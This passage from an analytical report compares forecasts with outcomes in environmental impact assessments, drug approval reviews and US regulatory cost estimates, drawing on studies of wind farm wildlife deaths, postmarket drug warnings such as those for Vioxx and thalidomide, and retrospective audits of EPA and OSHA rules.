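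Bird deaths at wind farms are another expected effect that is hard to predict. Developers proposed 53 wind farms near Tarifa in southern Spain, beside the Strait of Gibraltar, a major migration route. In 1999 and 2000, observers spent 7,267 hours counting birds crossing these sites. The planning authorities used the counts, along with information about nests and endangered species, to sort the sites into three levels of risk, then approved 20 and refused 33. After the approved farms opened, trained observers searched under every turbine every day for carcasses.

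*Weak relationship between risk assessment studies and recorded mortality in wind farms*, by Ferrer, de Lucas and colleagues, compared the bird counts from risk assessments with the deaths recorded at 20 wind farms. Searchers had found 596 dead birds, including 138 griffon vultures, and the death rate of 1.33 birds per turbine per year was among the highest ever recorded. The number of birds that observers had counted per hour explained 0.04% of the variation in deaths between farms. For griffon vultures alone the figure was 14%, which could still be chance with so few farms. Some of the sites that had looked safest had some of the highest death rates. One of the paper's authors worked for the consultancy that had carried out the original counts, so the criticism came partly from inside.

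As with other refused plans, nobody knows how many birds turbines would have killed at the 33 refused sites. If they would have killed far more there than at the approved sites, the counts served their main purpose, and we have no particular reason to expect them to rank the remaining sites well. Ferrer and colleagues reply that the vulture and kestrel counts at approved and refused sites overlapped heavily, and that the death rates were too high for a method meant to identify safe sites. I'd consider this a partial answer at best if not for what they found about the turbines themselves.

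On average, observers had counted about twice as many raptors per hour at the refused sites as at the approved ones, so the refusals may well have saved birds. But deaths varied more than twice as much between turbines on the same farm as between farms. Soaring birds follow air currents shaped by the terrain, so the number a turbine kills can depend more on its exact position than on how many birds fly over the site. The assessors had correctly identified bird deaths as a risk, but they had counted birds across whole sites rather than at individual turbine locations, which nobody had chosen yet.

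British assessors often failed to predict harm to bats. In *Ecological impact assessments fail to reduce risk of bat casualties*, Lintott, Richardson and colleagues (2016) used searches for dead bats at 46 wind farms and obtained the assessments for 29 of them. At 18 of the 29, the assessors either decided that a bat survey was unnecessary or concluded that the project would have no significant effect on protected species. Bats died at half of those 18 sites, at rates of 1 to 64 a month between July and October. One death a month may not matter much to a bat population, but 64 is a serious miss for a site where no significant effect was predicted.

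The assessments had some predictive value, as their ranking of the 29 sites by risk agreed weakly with the ranking by deaths (a correlation of 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement). But where the assessors had recognised a significant risk, mitigation did not remove it, and one of the sites with mitigation had the highest death rate. One difficulty is that turbines may attract bats, perhaps because insects gather there or because the machines emit ultrasound. A survey done before construction can't count bats that will come only after the turbines are up.

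Forecasts of benefits can also be wrong. Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Years late and millions short*, audited three coal mines in habitat that endangered caribou depend on in British Columbia, Canada. The mines delivered 59% of the forecast jobs and 34% of the forecast company tax revenue. The sample is small, and a weak coal market could have hurt all three mines at once. But officials had approved the mines on the grounds that the benefits outweighed the damage, so an error this large could have changed the decision even if every forecast about the caribou had been right.

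The errors at the metal mines, the bat sites and the coal mines all made the projects look better than they were. Biased consultants could cause that, but so could honest ones. If assessors make random errors in both directions and officials approve the projects with the best forecasts, the approved projects will have more forecasts that were too optimistic than too pessimistic, because many of the pessimistic ones led to refusals. An audit of approved projects would then find optimism even if nobody was biased. Researchers also tend to measure effects they already suspect are a problem, so these audits probably overstate how badly assessors predict a typical effect.

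### Effects beyond the boundary of the study

Impact statements omit some effects because the assessors drew the study's boundary too tightly. *A Policy Analysis of Biodiversity Offsetting* defines effects in the usual way: a direct effect happens at the same time and place as the activity that causes it, an indirect effect happens later or farther away, and a cumulative effect is what a project does in combination with other past, present and foreseeable actions.

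Mining in the Brazilian Amazon shows how much damage can lie outside an assessment's boundary. In *Mining drives extensive deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, Sonter, Herrera and colleagues (2017) estimated that mining had increased forest loss up to 70 km beyond the land that mining companies leased. This extra clearing came to 11,670 square kilometres between 2005 and 2015, about 9% of all forest loss in the Amazon in that period and 12 times the loss inside the leases. Companies had built roads and other infrastructure, towns had grown to house the workers, and other businesses had followed. The researchers write that licensing had neglected these losses because nobody knew their full extent.

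The figure depends on a statistical comparison, since satellite images don't show why trees were cut down. Even the figure for direct losses depends on where the boundary is drawn. *A pantropical assessment of deforestation caused by industrial mining* covered 26 tropical countries and counted direct losses only on land that mines occupied. Its figure for direct losses in Brazil was about a third of the earlier figure for whole concessions in the Amazon. It also found indirect losses in about two-thirds of the countries.

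Roads are a clearer case because their effect is well known. They let loggers and settlers reach forest that they couldn't reach before. According to the Ensia essay, 95% of deforestation in the Amazon happens within 5.5 km of a road. Yet assessors concluded that a 900-kilometre highway through the Brazilian rainforest would cause no net increase in deforestation. Independent analysts forecast additional losses of up to 39 million hectares by 2050, an area larger than Japan. Both are forecasts, and 39 million hectares is an upper limit, but "no net increase" is hard to reconcile with the effects of earlier roads.

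The essay also reports that assessors of a housing project in Panama listed 12 common bird species, while an expert who surveyed the same area found 121, including rare and threatened ones. For large dams in the Brazilian Amazon, assessors underestimated the area that would be flooded by an average of 65%. A critic chose these examples to make a case, so they don't show how often assessments are wrong. The Panama case does show that assessors can go wrong at the first step, when they describe what is already there, and better forecasting can't correct that error.

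For *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (2020), Singh, Lerner and colleagues read 68 recent statements from British Columbia, California, Veracruz in Mexico, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. They checked whether the assessors had used methods that could have found the important effects, but didn't check what happened after the projects went ahead.

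The cumulative effect of two pressures on an ecosystem can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Assessors explicitly considered either possibility in only 4% of the statements. In another 15% they assumed that effects simply add up. In 53% they described a method for assessing cumulative effects but did not mention interactions, and in 28% they gave no method. Jervis's warning about interactions seems to have had little influence on assessors. Only three of the 68 statements contained a model that traced how each activity would affect each part of the environment.

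The assessors also looked too few years ahead. Nine of the statements concerned mines that could produce acid drainage, which forms when certain rocks meet air and water and can continue for decades or centuries after a mine closes. Most of these assessors considered no more than four years after closure, and only one used a period in line with the published research. An audit ten years after closure could find every forecast accurate without covering most of the period in which the harm would occur.

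Singh and colleagues found that assessors placed the same faith in mitigation that had misled assessors at the American mines. In 13 of the statements, the assessors had judged how serious each effect would be before and after mitigation. They proposed remedies for 447 significant effects and decided that 425 of these, or 95%, would no longer be significant afterwards. Singh and colleagues found no statement in which the assessors had documented both how well the remedies worked and how uncertain that was. In some statements, the assessors promised remedies only "where feasible" or "to the extent possible". The predicted success rate of 95% looks very optimistic given that mitigation failed at 64% of the mines, though that figure is not a fair estimate for all projects, because remedies may well work more often for dust and noise than for acid drainage.

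When Singh and colleagues collected their data, authorities had approved 78% of the projects, rejected 4% and not yet decided on the other 18%. They had therefore approved about 95% of the projects they had decided on. Defenders of the process can reply that refusals are only a small part of what it achieves. Developers who expect a hostile assessment may drop or move a project before anybody writes a statement, and assessors may persuade developers to change a design. Singh and colleagues accept that this could explain why statements list so few significant effects. Their other explanation is that the methods are biased against finding any, and this must be at least part of the reason, given how thinly the statements treat cumulative effects and mitigation.

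### The Seven County ruling

On 29 May 2025, the US Supreme Court gave federal agencies more freedom to leave indirect effects out of environmental reviews. The case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, concerned an 88-mile railway in the Uinta Basin, an oil-producing region of Utah. Environmental groups and a Colorado county had challenged the railway's approval by the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that licenses railways. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the dispute was over whether the Board had to study the extra oil drilling that the railway might encourage in the basin and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. A federal appeals court threw out the approval in 2023, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision by 8 votes to 0.

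Kranz and Perls (2025) explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that, under the new rule, an agency need not analyse the upstream or downstream effects of other projects if those projects are separate in time or place from the one under review, or are outside the agency's control. Here the oil wells are upstream of the railway and the refineries are downstream. Courts reviewing environmental documents must also give agencies "substantial" deference, so a judge who would have included more effects should usually accept the agency's choice.

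According to Bloomberg Law, an agency therefore no longer has to study the effects of a separate project just because they are foreseeable, or because that project would not happen without the one under review. Under Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion, a review may still need to cover effects of the project itself that appear later or farther away, such as polluted run-off that harms fish many miles down a river. A mine's impact statement would still need to include acid drainage, even if it began long after the mine had closed. Agencies may also choose to study separate projects. The law firm Foley Hoag says the ruling gives them discretion to omit the effects of those projects, and thinks it could both shorten and weaken reviews.

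The Court's practical argument for the narrower boundary was that the Board licenses railways and has no power over oil wells or refineries, so a long study of them might not change anything it could lawfully do. Three justices, in a separate opinion by Sonia Sotomayor, would have decided the case on that point alone. Kavanaugh went further and complained that opponents of projects had turned a modest procedural requirement into a tool for stopping or delaying construction. Every extra effect an agency must study gives opponents another possible mistake to challenge in court, and delaying a worthwhile project can itself do harm.

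But the wells and refineries will affect the air and water whichever agency is responsible for them. Other authorities may review each well or refinery separately, but this can leave nobody responsible for the combined effect, the kind Singh and colleagues found assessors handled worst. The ruling also complicates any future audit. Everyone in the case knew that drilling and refining might follow, so leaving them out of the statement would not show that the reviewers had failed to foresee them. An auditor who checks only the effects the law required the Board to study would find no omission, even if the oil wells did far more damage than the railway.

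## How often do approved drugs prove to have serious unknown risks?

Drug regulators have an advantage over environmental assessors because, before they approve a drug, they can see what it did to a sample of the people it will affect. They also leave a better record of what they missed. When a serious new risk emerges, they usually add a warning to the drug's official label or take the drug off the market. Researchers can therefore count how many of the drugs approved in a given period later received such a warning or were withdrawn.

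### What reviewers see before approval

In the United States, the company that wants to sell a drug runs the trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* describes three phases of trials. Phase I usually tests doses on a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II tests the drug on patients, often a few hundred. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, usually assigned at random. Most trials that the FDA bases its approvals on enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge's *Postmarket safety events common in FDA-approved drugs*.

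Regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan agreed in the 1990s on how many people should take a drug before approval. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) sets out their guideline for drugs used long-term against conditions that do not threaten life. It calls for about 1,500 people in total, including 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 treated for a year. Companies may need to test more people if animal tests or similar drugs suggest a danger that appears late, or if the drug's benefit is small.

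The guideline also says that these studies shouldn't be expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. Regulators who follow it approve drugs knowing that some rare harms may be undiscovered, because finding them would take far more patients and delay useful treatments.

### What a trial can detect

Suppose a drug seriously harms a share *p* of the people who take it. Each patient escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* patients in a trial escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So

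chance of seeing at least one case = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A trial of 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 people, and a 26% chance for a harm that affects 1 in 10,000. With the guideline's 1,500 patients, those chances fall to 78% and 14%. If a million people later take the drug, the 1-in-10,000 harm will injure about 100 of them, even though the larger trial had roughly a three-in-four chance of including no cases of it.

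These figures overstate the chance of noticing a harm, because reviewers may dismiss a single case of liver failure as a coincidence. If it takes three cases to make them suspicious, that chance drops from 95% to 58% for a 1-in-1,000 harm among 3,000 patients.

The same formula shows what reviewers can conclude when a trial finds no cases. They can find the risk *p* that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p* the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of *n* patients suffers the harm, the true risk is probably no higher than 3 in *n*. The guideline applies this rule to the group treated for a year. If none of 100 patients has a serious reaction, there is reasonable assurance that the risk is at most 3%. For a trial of 1,500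 patients with no cases, the limit is 1 in 500, which still allows for 2,000 injuries among a million users.

All of this assumes that the harm appears while the trial is running. If a drug causes cancer after five years, a six-month trial will miss it however many patients take part. Canada approved a synthetic form of the hormone calcitonin in 1992, and it stayed on the market for 21 years before cancers among its users led to its withdrawal, as Lexchin (2014) reports in *How safe are new drugs?*

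Harms that look like ordinary illness are even harder to find. Two drugs might each harm 1 extra patient in 1,000. If one causes a blood disorder that people rarely get otherwise, two or three cases among 3,000 patients would stand out. If the other causes heart attacks, and 10 in 1,000 of its patients would have had one anyway, a trial with 3,000 patients on the drug and 3,000 on a placebo would produce about 33 heart attacks in the drug group and 30 in the placebo group. That difference would be hard to notice, because chance alone often makes two such groups differ by 8.

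If *b* is the background risk and *d* is the extra risk from the drug, a trial needs about

7.85 × [*b*(1 − *b*) + (*b* + *d*)(1 − *b* − *d*)] / *d*²

patients in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. For the heart attack drug, that comes to about 163,000 patients in each group. The guideline does recognise the problem and says that trials may need to be larger when a drug might add to an illness that is already common, but no company could run a trial of that size for an ordinary drug. Wide use doesn't make the harm obvious either, since a doctor whose 65-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect the tablets. A million users would meanwhile suffer 1,000 extra heart attacks.

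### How many drugs get serious warnings later

Trials this small are bound to miss some risks. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) measured how often this happens. The FDA approved 222 new drugs from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 183 were conventional drugs and 39 were biologics, which manufacturers make from living cells. The researchers followed all 222 until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years.

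They counted 123 safety events: 3 withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. A boxed warning, printed inside a black border, is the most prominent kind on an American drug label. A safety communication is a public notice about a new concern. The events affected 71 of the drugs, or 32%, and the median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

After adjustment for other factors, events were 3.8 times as frequent for psychiatric drugs. They were 2.2 times as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early evidence, such as a laboratory measurement, instead of proof that patients benefit. They were 1.9 times as frequent for biologics and for drugs that the FDA approved close to its legal deadline. Drugs that it reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as others.

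Similar counts exist for other periods and countries. In *FDA Drug Review* (1990), the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, compared the original and latest labels of 198 drugs word for word. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) is based on a search of 26 annual volumes of a standard drug reference book. The newest American count is *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, February 2026). For Europe, *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* (Zeitoun, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2014) uses regulators' letters to doctors from four countries.

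| Study | Drugs and approval years | What counted as an event | Share of drugs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 198, US, 1976–85 | Withdrawal or any serious new risk on the label | 51.5% |
| Lasser and colleagues | 548, US, 1975–99 | Withdrawal or new boxed warning | 10.2% |
| Downing and colleagues | 222, US, 2001–10 | Withdrawal, new boxed warning or safety communication | 32.0% |
| Doernberg and colleagues | 560, US, 2001–19 | Withdrawal, new boxed warning or safety communication | 23.2% |
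| Zeitoun and colleagues | 185, Europe, 2001–10 | Withdrawal or safety letter to doctors | 28.6% |
| Lexchin | 528, Canada, 1990–2009 | Withdrawal only | 4.2% |

The 10.2% figure understates the long-run risk, because many of the 548 drugs had been on sale for only a few years. Lasser and colleagues used survival analysis to account for this, and estimated that a new drug has a 20% chance of receiving a boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years.

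Regulators may have improved since then, but the evidence is weak. In Doernberg and colleagues' study, 20.7% of the drugs approved before a 2007 safety law took effect had an event within five years, compared with 14.4% of those approved afterwards. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Hurried reviews may explain some of the missed risks, but the evidence is mixed. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reports that after a 1992 law designed to speed up approvals, 26.7 of every 100 new drugs later received a boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21.2 of every 100 before it. The finding about deadlines also fits this explanation, but the good record of the very fast reviews does not. Doernberg and colleagues found that drugs whose reviews had taken more than 400 days tended to have their first safety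 event sooner. Reviewers presumably finish quickly with a drug that looks straightforward and spend longer on one that worries them, so the length of a review would reflect both how risky the drug looked and how carefully they checked it.

### What counts as serious

The shares in the table range from 4% to over 50% largely because the researchers counted different things. The share also varies with what is counted within a single group of drugs. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* followed 214 drugs for rare diseases and found that 69.2% had some safety-related change to their labels, 14.5% had a change that the researchers classed as severe, and 3.7% had a new boxed warning. None left the market permanently for safety reasons.

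GAO defined serious risks broadly, counting any important new warning about a reaction that could put a patient in hospital, lengthen a hospital stay, cause severe or permanent disability, or kill. It also included reactions that the FDA had known about at approval but later judged much more concerning, which are closer to underestimates than omissions. The US health department objected that the results would frighten people away from lifesaving drugs and make reviewers look negligent for missing risks that no review could have found. GAO replied that 96 of the 102 affected drugs were still on the market, so the FDA evidently thought their benefits outweighed their risks. GAO had not tried to find out whether reviewers could have caught the risks earlier.

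Somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of approved drugs later receive a new boxed warning or are withdrawn, depending on the period and on how long researchers follow them. This is probably the closest equivalent to the failure rate among approved plans that this report is trying to estimate. Withdrawals alone are much rarer, at 1.4% of drugs in the newest American study, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, and 5.5% in a European study that Lexchin cites.

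Robert Temple and Martin Himmel of the FDA defended the agency's record against Lasser's findings in 2002. They argued that new warnings were inevitable, but that risks important enough to change how doctors used a drug were uncommon (reported in *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002)). They have a point, because a boxed warning often concerns a rare reaction, and most patients can keep taking the drug. But even when few drugs are withdrawn, many people may have taken them. Lasser and colleagues report that nearly 20 million Americans took at least one of the five drugs that left the market between September 1997 and September 1998.

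### When a warning is a good sign

The number of new warnings depends on how hard an agency looks for new risks, as well as on how many its reviewers missed. An agency that never looked would issue no warnings. Joseph Ross, who worked on the study of 222 drugs, told MDedge that the number of safety communications meant the FDA was doing a good job of following drugs after approval.

The European figures support this view. Regulators in the four countries were mostly judging the same drugs, yet the French regulator issued a safety letter or withdrawal for 28.3% of them and the Spanish regulator for 11.4%. French patients are unlikely to be more than twice as vulnerable as Spanish ones, so most of the gap must come from what the regulators did or published. In the newest American cohort, drugs for rare diseases went much longer than other drugs before their first safety event. They may be no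 safer, since drugs with few users produce few cases to notice.

Canada's record is ambiguous in the same way. The share of drugs later withdrawn stayed between 3.9% and 4.4% across four five-year periods. But reports of adverse reactions rose by 799% between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. Lexchin suggests that regulators may have become better at finding harm after approval and worse at keeping dangerous drugs out, and that the two changes cancelled out. The figures would look the same if neither had changed and doctors had started reporting more of the reactions they saw.

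Some warnings are also wrong. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings* explains that the FDA may require a boxed warning without proof that the drug caused the harm. In 2009 the FDA required boxed warnings about psychiatric side effects for Chantix and Zyban, two drugs that help people stop smoking. It later removed both warnings, as Racoosin (2025) recounted in a talk. A study that counts new boxed warnings as missed risks would include these two, even though at least part of the concern was a false alarm.

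### Could reviewers have found more?

*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) used an internal FDA database to examine whether anything in a drug's application predicted later safety problems. Of 219 drugs, 30 later received boxed warnings and 11 left the market for safety reasons. Neither the size of the trials nor the time allowed for review made a detectable difference. Drugs that already had a boxed warning at approval were 3.9 times as likely to get another, usually for an unrelated risk. The researchers concluded that reviewers probably could not have predicted most of these events from the data they had.

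The finding about trial size is less surprising than it sounds, because enlarging a trial from 3,000 patients to 5,000 raises the chance of seeing a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 patients only from 26% to 39%. Regulators also ask for larger trials when a drug already worries them, which would hide some of the benefit of size. The study tested only information that is easy to put into numbers, so a reviewer may still have written down the right suspicion.

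Sometimes reviewers saw evidence of a danger before approval but accepted the risk or underestimated it. Before the FDA approved alosetron, a bowel drug, trials had linked it to a dangerous loss of blood flow to the colon. The FDA also approved the antibiotic grepafloxacin despite reports of disturbed heart rhythm and two possible deaths. Lasser and colleagues point out that both drugs later left the market because of those effects.

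Reviewers also disagree with one another. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* found 12 disputes between 2011 and 2015 over whether to approve a drug. In 11 of them, the agency approved the drug on condition of further study or special safety measures. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, but it means the agency can approve a drug over the objections of some of its own experts.

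### Rofecoxib

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, is the best-known example of a drug whose harm looked like an ordinary illness. The FDA approved it for arthritis on 20 May 1999. Merck hoped to show that it was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller, and compared the two in VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 patients. Patients on rofecoxib had roughly half as many serious stomach and bowel problems as those on naproxen, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, but five times as many heart attacks, according to *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*.

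That result came in 2000, and the argument from then on was about what it meant. VIGOR had no placebo group, so either rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, as aspirin does. The trial's investigators favoured the second explanation. But a reviewer could have calculated in 2000 that if rofecoxib was harmless, naproxen must have prevented about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin can. Chance may have exaggerated the difference between the two groups.

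In February 2001 the FDA prepared two reports on the possible heart risk. The agency required Merck to add precautions to the label but did not ask for the further safety trials outside scientists were urging, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*.

In 2004, a trial of whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel showed by accident that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events. Among 2,586 patients, 46 of those on rofecoxib had such an event, compared with 26 on the placebo. That is about 16 extra events for every 1,000 people treated for up to three years, which *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* calculates could mean several thousand extra events in Australia alone. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide that September. It had been the tenth most prescribed medicine in Canada the year before.

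Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) combined the earlier trials in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* and found that patients on rofecoxib had 2.24 times the risk of a heart attack. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. But most of the evidence came from comparisons with naproxen. Against a placebo, the ratio was 1.04, with a margin of error that ran from a two-thirds reduction in risk to a tripling (AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*). Those figures did not rule out the possibility that naproxen had a protective effect.

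A later analysis pooled all of Merck's placebo-controlled trials, including unpublished ones, which avoided the problem of naproxen. It found a trend towards harm by December 2000 and a borderline statistically significant result by June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal, as HealthDay's *Rofecoxib Cardiovascular Risk Apparent in Late 2000* reports. The researchers had all been consultants for people suing Merck. Checking the data repeatedly as they accumulate also makes it more likely that a result will reach statistical significance by chance. Still, the estimated increase in risk persisted as more data came in, at 39% by April 2002 and 43% by September 2004.

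The reviewers in 1999 had a much harder task. If the extra risk in the bowel trial was spread evenly over three years, then 1,500 patients treated for six months would have had about 9 events, compared with 5 among the same number on a placebo, a difference too small to tell from chance. Merck maintained that the danger began only after 18 months, in which case a six-month trial would have shown nothing. The risk can fairly be called unknown at approval, but from 2001 the FDA and Merck had a specific warning and the means to test it. A count of drugs with later safety events doesn't separate the excusable miss in 1999 from the much less excusable delay that followed.

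### Thalidomide

When reviewers refuse a plan, there is usually no evidence of what it would have done. Thalidomide is an exception, because other countries had approved it. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the drug in the United States as a sedative. It was already popular in West Germany. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. By law, Merrell could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

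Kelsey objected that the evidence of safety was too weak, and kept sending the application back while Merrell complained about the delay. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in the hands and feet of people who had taken thalidomide for a long time. She reasoned that a drug that damaged adult nerves might also harm a fetus, and asked Merrell to show that it was safe in pregnancy. That November the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. By then the drug had injured about 10,000 children around the world.

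Kelsey had noticed that nobody had good evidence about pregnancy, and she refused to treat a lack of reported harm as proof of safety, though she had not predicted the limb defects. The detection formula shows why she was right. Thalidomide was very dangerous to a fetus during a few weeks of early pregnancy, but if a trial includes no women at that stage, *n* is zero, so the chance of seeing a case is also zero, however large *p* is.

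Kelsey's caution would have looked like obstruction if thalidomide had been as safe as Merrell thought, and the same standard of proof must delay some good drugs. Her refusal to approve thalidomide also did not protect everyone. The law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research with very little supervision, and Merrell had sent thalidomide tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors while Kelsey was still asking for data. The drug caused birth defects in at least 17 children in the United States, some of whose mothers had taken those tablets.

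## How well does regulatory review predict what a rule will do?

Drug reviewers have trial results, but an agency that writes a rule for power stations or carmakers can rarely test it first, so it has to estimate the effects. Researchers have compared some of these estimates with what happened afterwards, mostly to check whether a rule cost as much as the agency predicted.

### How an agency makes its estimate

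Since 1981, presidents have required US federal agencies to prepare a regulatory impact analysis for every major rule, roughly one that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. An agency's staff or contractors start with a baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the rule. They then estimate how many firms the rule covers, how those firms will comply and what that will cost. For the benefits, they estimate how much the rule will reduce pollution, illness or injury and, if they can, put a dollar value on that reduction.

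Errors in these steps can hide one another. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, a 1999 working paper by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, gives an invented example. An industry has 100 plants that each emit 100 units of pollution a day, and a rule will bring each down to 25 units at a cost of $200,000 per plant. The agency forecasts a total cut of 7,500 units for $20 million, or $2,667 a unit. But suppose each plant had been emitting only 50 units. The rule would still cost $20 million but would cut pollution by only 2,500 units, at $8,000 each, and an auditor who checked only the total cost would miss the error.

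The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in the White House, reviews the analysis and can send it back. The public can comment on the proposed rule, and the agency often changes it in response. The quality of the analyses varies a lot. Robert Hahn and colleagues examined 48 from the late 1990s and found that 90% put a money value on costs, 50% put one on benefits, and only 29% subtracted costs from benefits (Harrington and Morgenstern 2004, *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses*). Most rules get much less attention. *Three Myths about Federal Regulation* reports that published rules rarely contain any numerical estimate of costs or benefits.

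There is little evidence on whether OMB stops the right rules. Scott Farrow studied 69 health and safety rules, of which OMB had sent back seven. The agencies eventually dropped all seven, but these rules cost only slightly more per life saved than the ones that went ahead. Harrington and Morgenstern warn that with only seven rejected rules, one unusual rule could distort the result. Agencies may also write better rules because they expect OMB to read them, and comparing rejected rules with accepted ones would not detect that.

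When Congress writes the main features of a policy into law, the agency and OMB can analyse those features but cannot reject them, and no one has to do a comparable analysis before Congress votes.

### Estimates and outcomes

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared estimates with outcomes for 28 rules, mostly from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Harrington and colleagues counted an estimate as accurate if the outcome fell within 25% of it or within the agency's stated range. The agencies overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3. The 1999 working paper covers 25 rules and explains the method in more detail.

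*Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) summarises nine newer case studies with 34 comparisons and finds a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) reports a count that OMB published in 2005. Nine of the cases in OMB's count came from the earlier work by Harrington and colleagues.

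| Source | What the agency forecast | Too high | About right | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 25 rules | Reduction in pollution or risk | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Same | Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Same | Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| OMB, in Simpson, 40 rules | Cost | 16 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Morgenstern, 12 comparisons | Cost | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
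| Morgenstern, 22 comparisons | Benefit or effectiveness | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Five of the ten cost overestimates Morgenstern reports come from one study of household appliances, and four come from one loan programme in four states, so as evidence they are closer to three independent results than to ten.

Many rules cost less than expected because they achieved less. When OSHA limited the fumes from coke ovens in the 1970s, the industry spent far less than the agency had forecast, largely because many firms did not fully comply. This counts as an overestimate of cost, but workers also breathed in more fumes than the agency had forecast. For EPA and OSHA rules, estimates of the cost per unit of reduction were too low about as often as they were too high, which is evidence against the suspicion that regulators understate costs to get their rules approved.

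Unforeseen innovation was the other main cause. Analysts had expected scrubbers to remove 80–85% of the sulphur dioxide from power station smoke, but they typically removed about 95%. Some of the cheaper methods were very simple. In the 1970s, officials predicted that a limit on the pesticide hexachlorobenzene in beef would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers took precautions and had to destroy three.

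The agencies overestimated costs for seven of the eight rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. These rules let firms choose how to comply, which makes it easier for them to find a cheap method and harder for an analyst to predict which one they will use.

The review process can also push cost estimates upwards. Companies complain when an agency's figure is too low, and the agency corrects it, but nobody has much reason to complain when it is too high. Agencies also tend to soften a rule late in the process without recalculating its cost.

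*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 published studies of 13 EPA rules. Firms complied with 10 of the 13 rules in a different way than the EPA had expected. Some paper mills subject to a rule on bleaching, for example, switched to products that needed less bleach. The EPA had also expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives within ten years to meet a new emission standard, but they rebuilt only 6% of them. Such adaptations were much more common in this sample than stories about perverse effects would suggest, and most did not make the rule backfire.

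Fraas and colleagues could judge the EPA's estimate of total cost for only three rules. The EPA had probably overestimated two and got the third about right. They drew no general conclusion about bias, and their sample contained too many rules about fuel and emissions trading to represent the EPA's work as a whole. Good data are scarce throughout this field. Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, looked for past federal rules with a proper economic analysis of their effects and found five, all on road safety. Agencies issue 3,000 to 4,000 final rules a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of an Estimate of the Total Costs of Federal Regulations*.

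### Does a high average prove bias?

Some commentators have concluded from these counts that regulators systematically exaggerate costs. Simpson, an economist at the EPA, objects that the usual evidence would look much the same if the estimates were unbiased. An estimate is unbiased if it equals the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood.

Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150. The unbiased estimate is 100. If the rule turns out to cost 50, the ratio of estimate to outcome is 100/50 = 2. If it costs 150, the ratio is 100/150 = 0.67. The average ratio is therefore

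½ × 2 + ½ × 0.67 = 1.33

A researcher who averaged such ratios over many rules would conclude that the agency had overestimated costs by a third, even though its estimates were right on average. This happens because the estimate is divided by the outcome, so a very low outcome produces a huge ratio, while a very high one can only bring the ratio down towards zero. Dividing each outcome by the estimate instead gives ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1.

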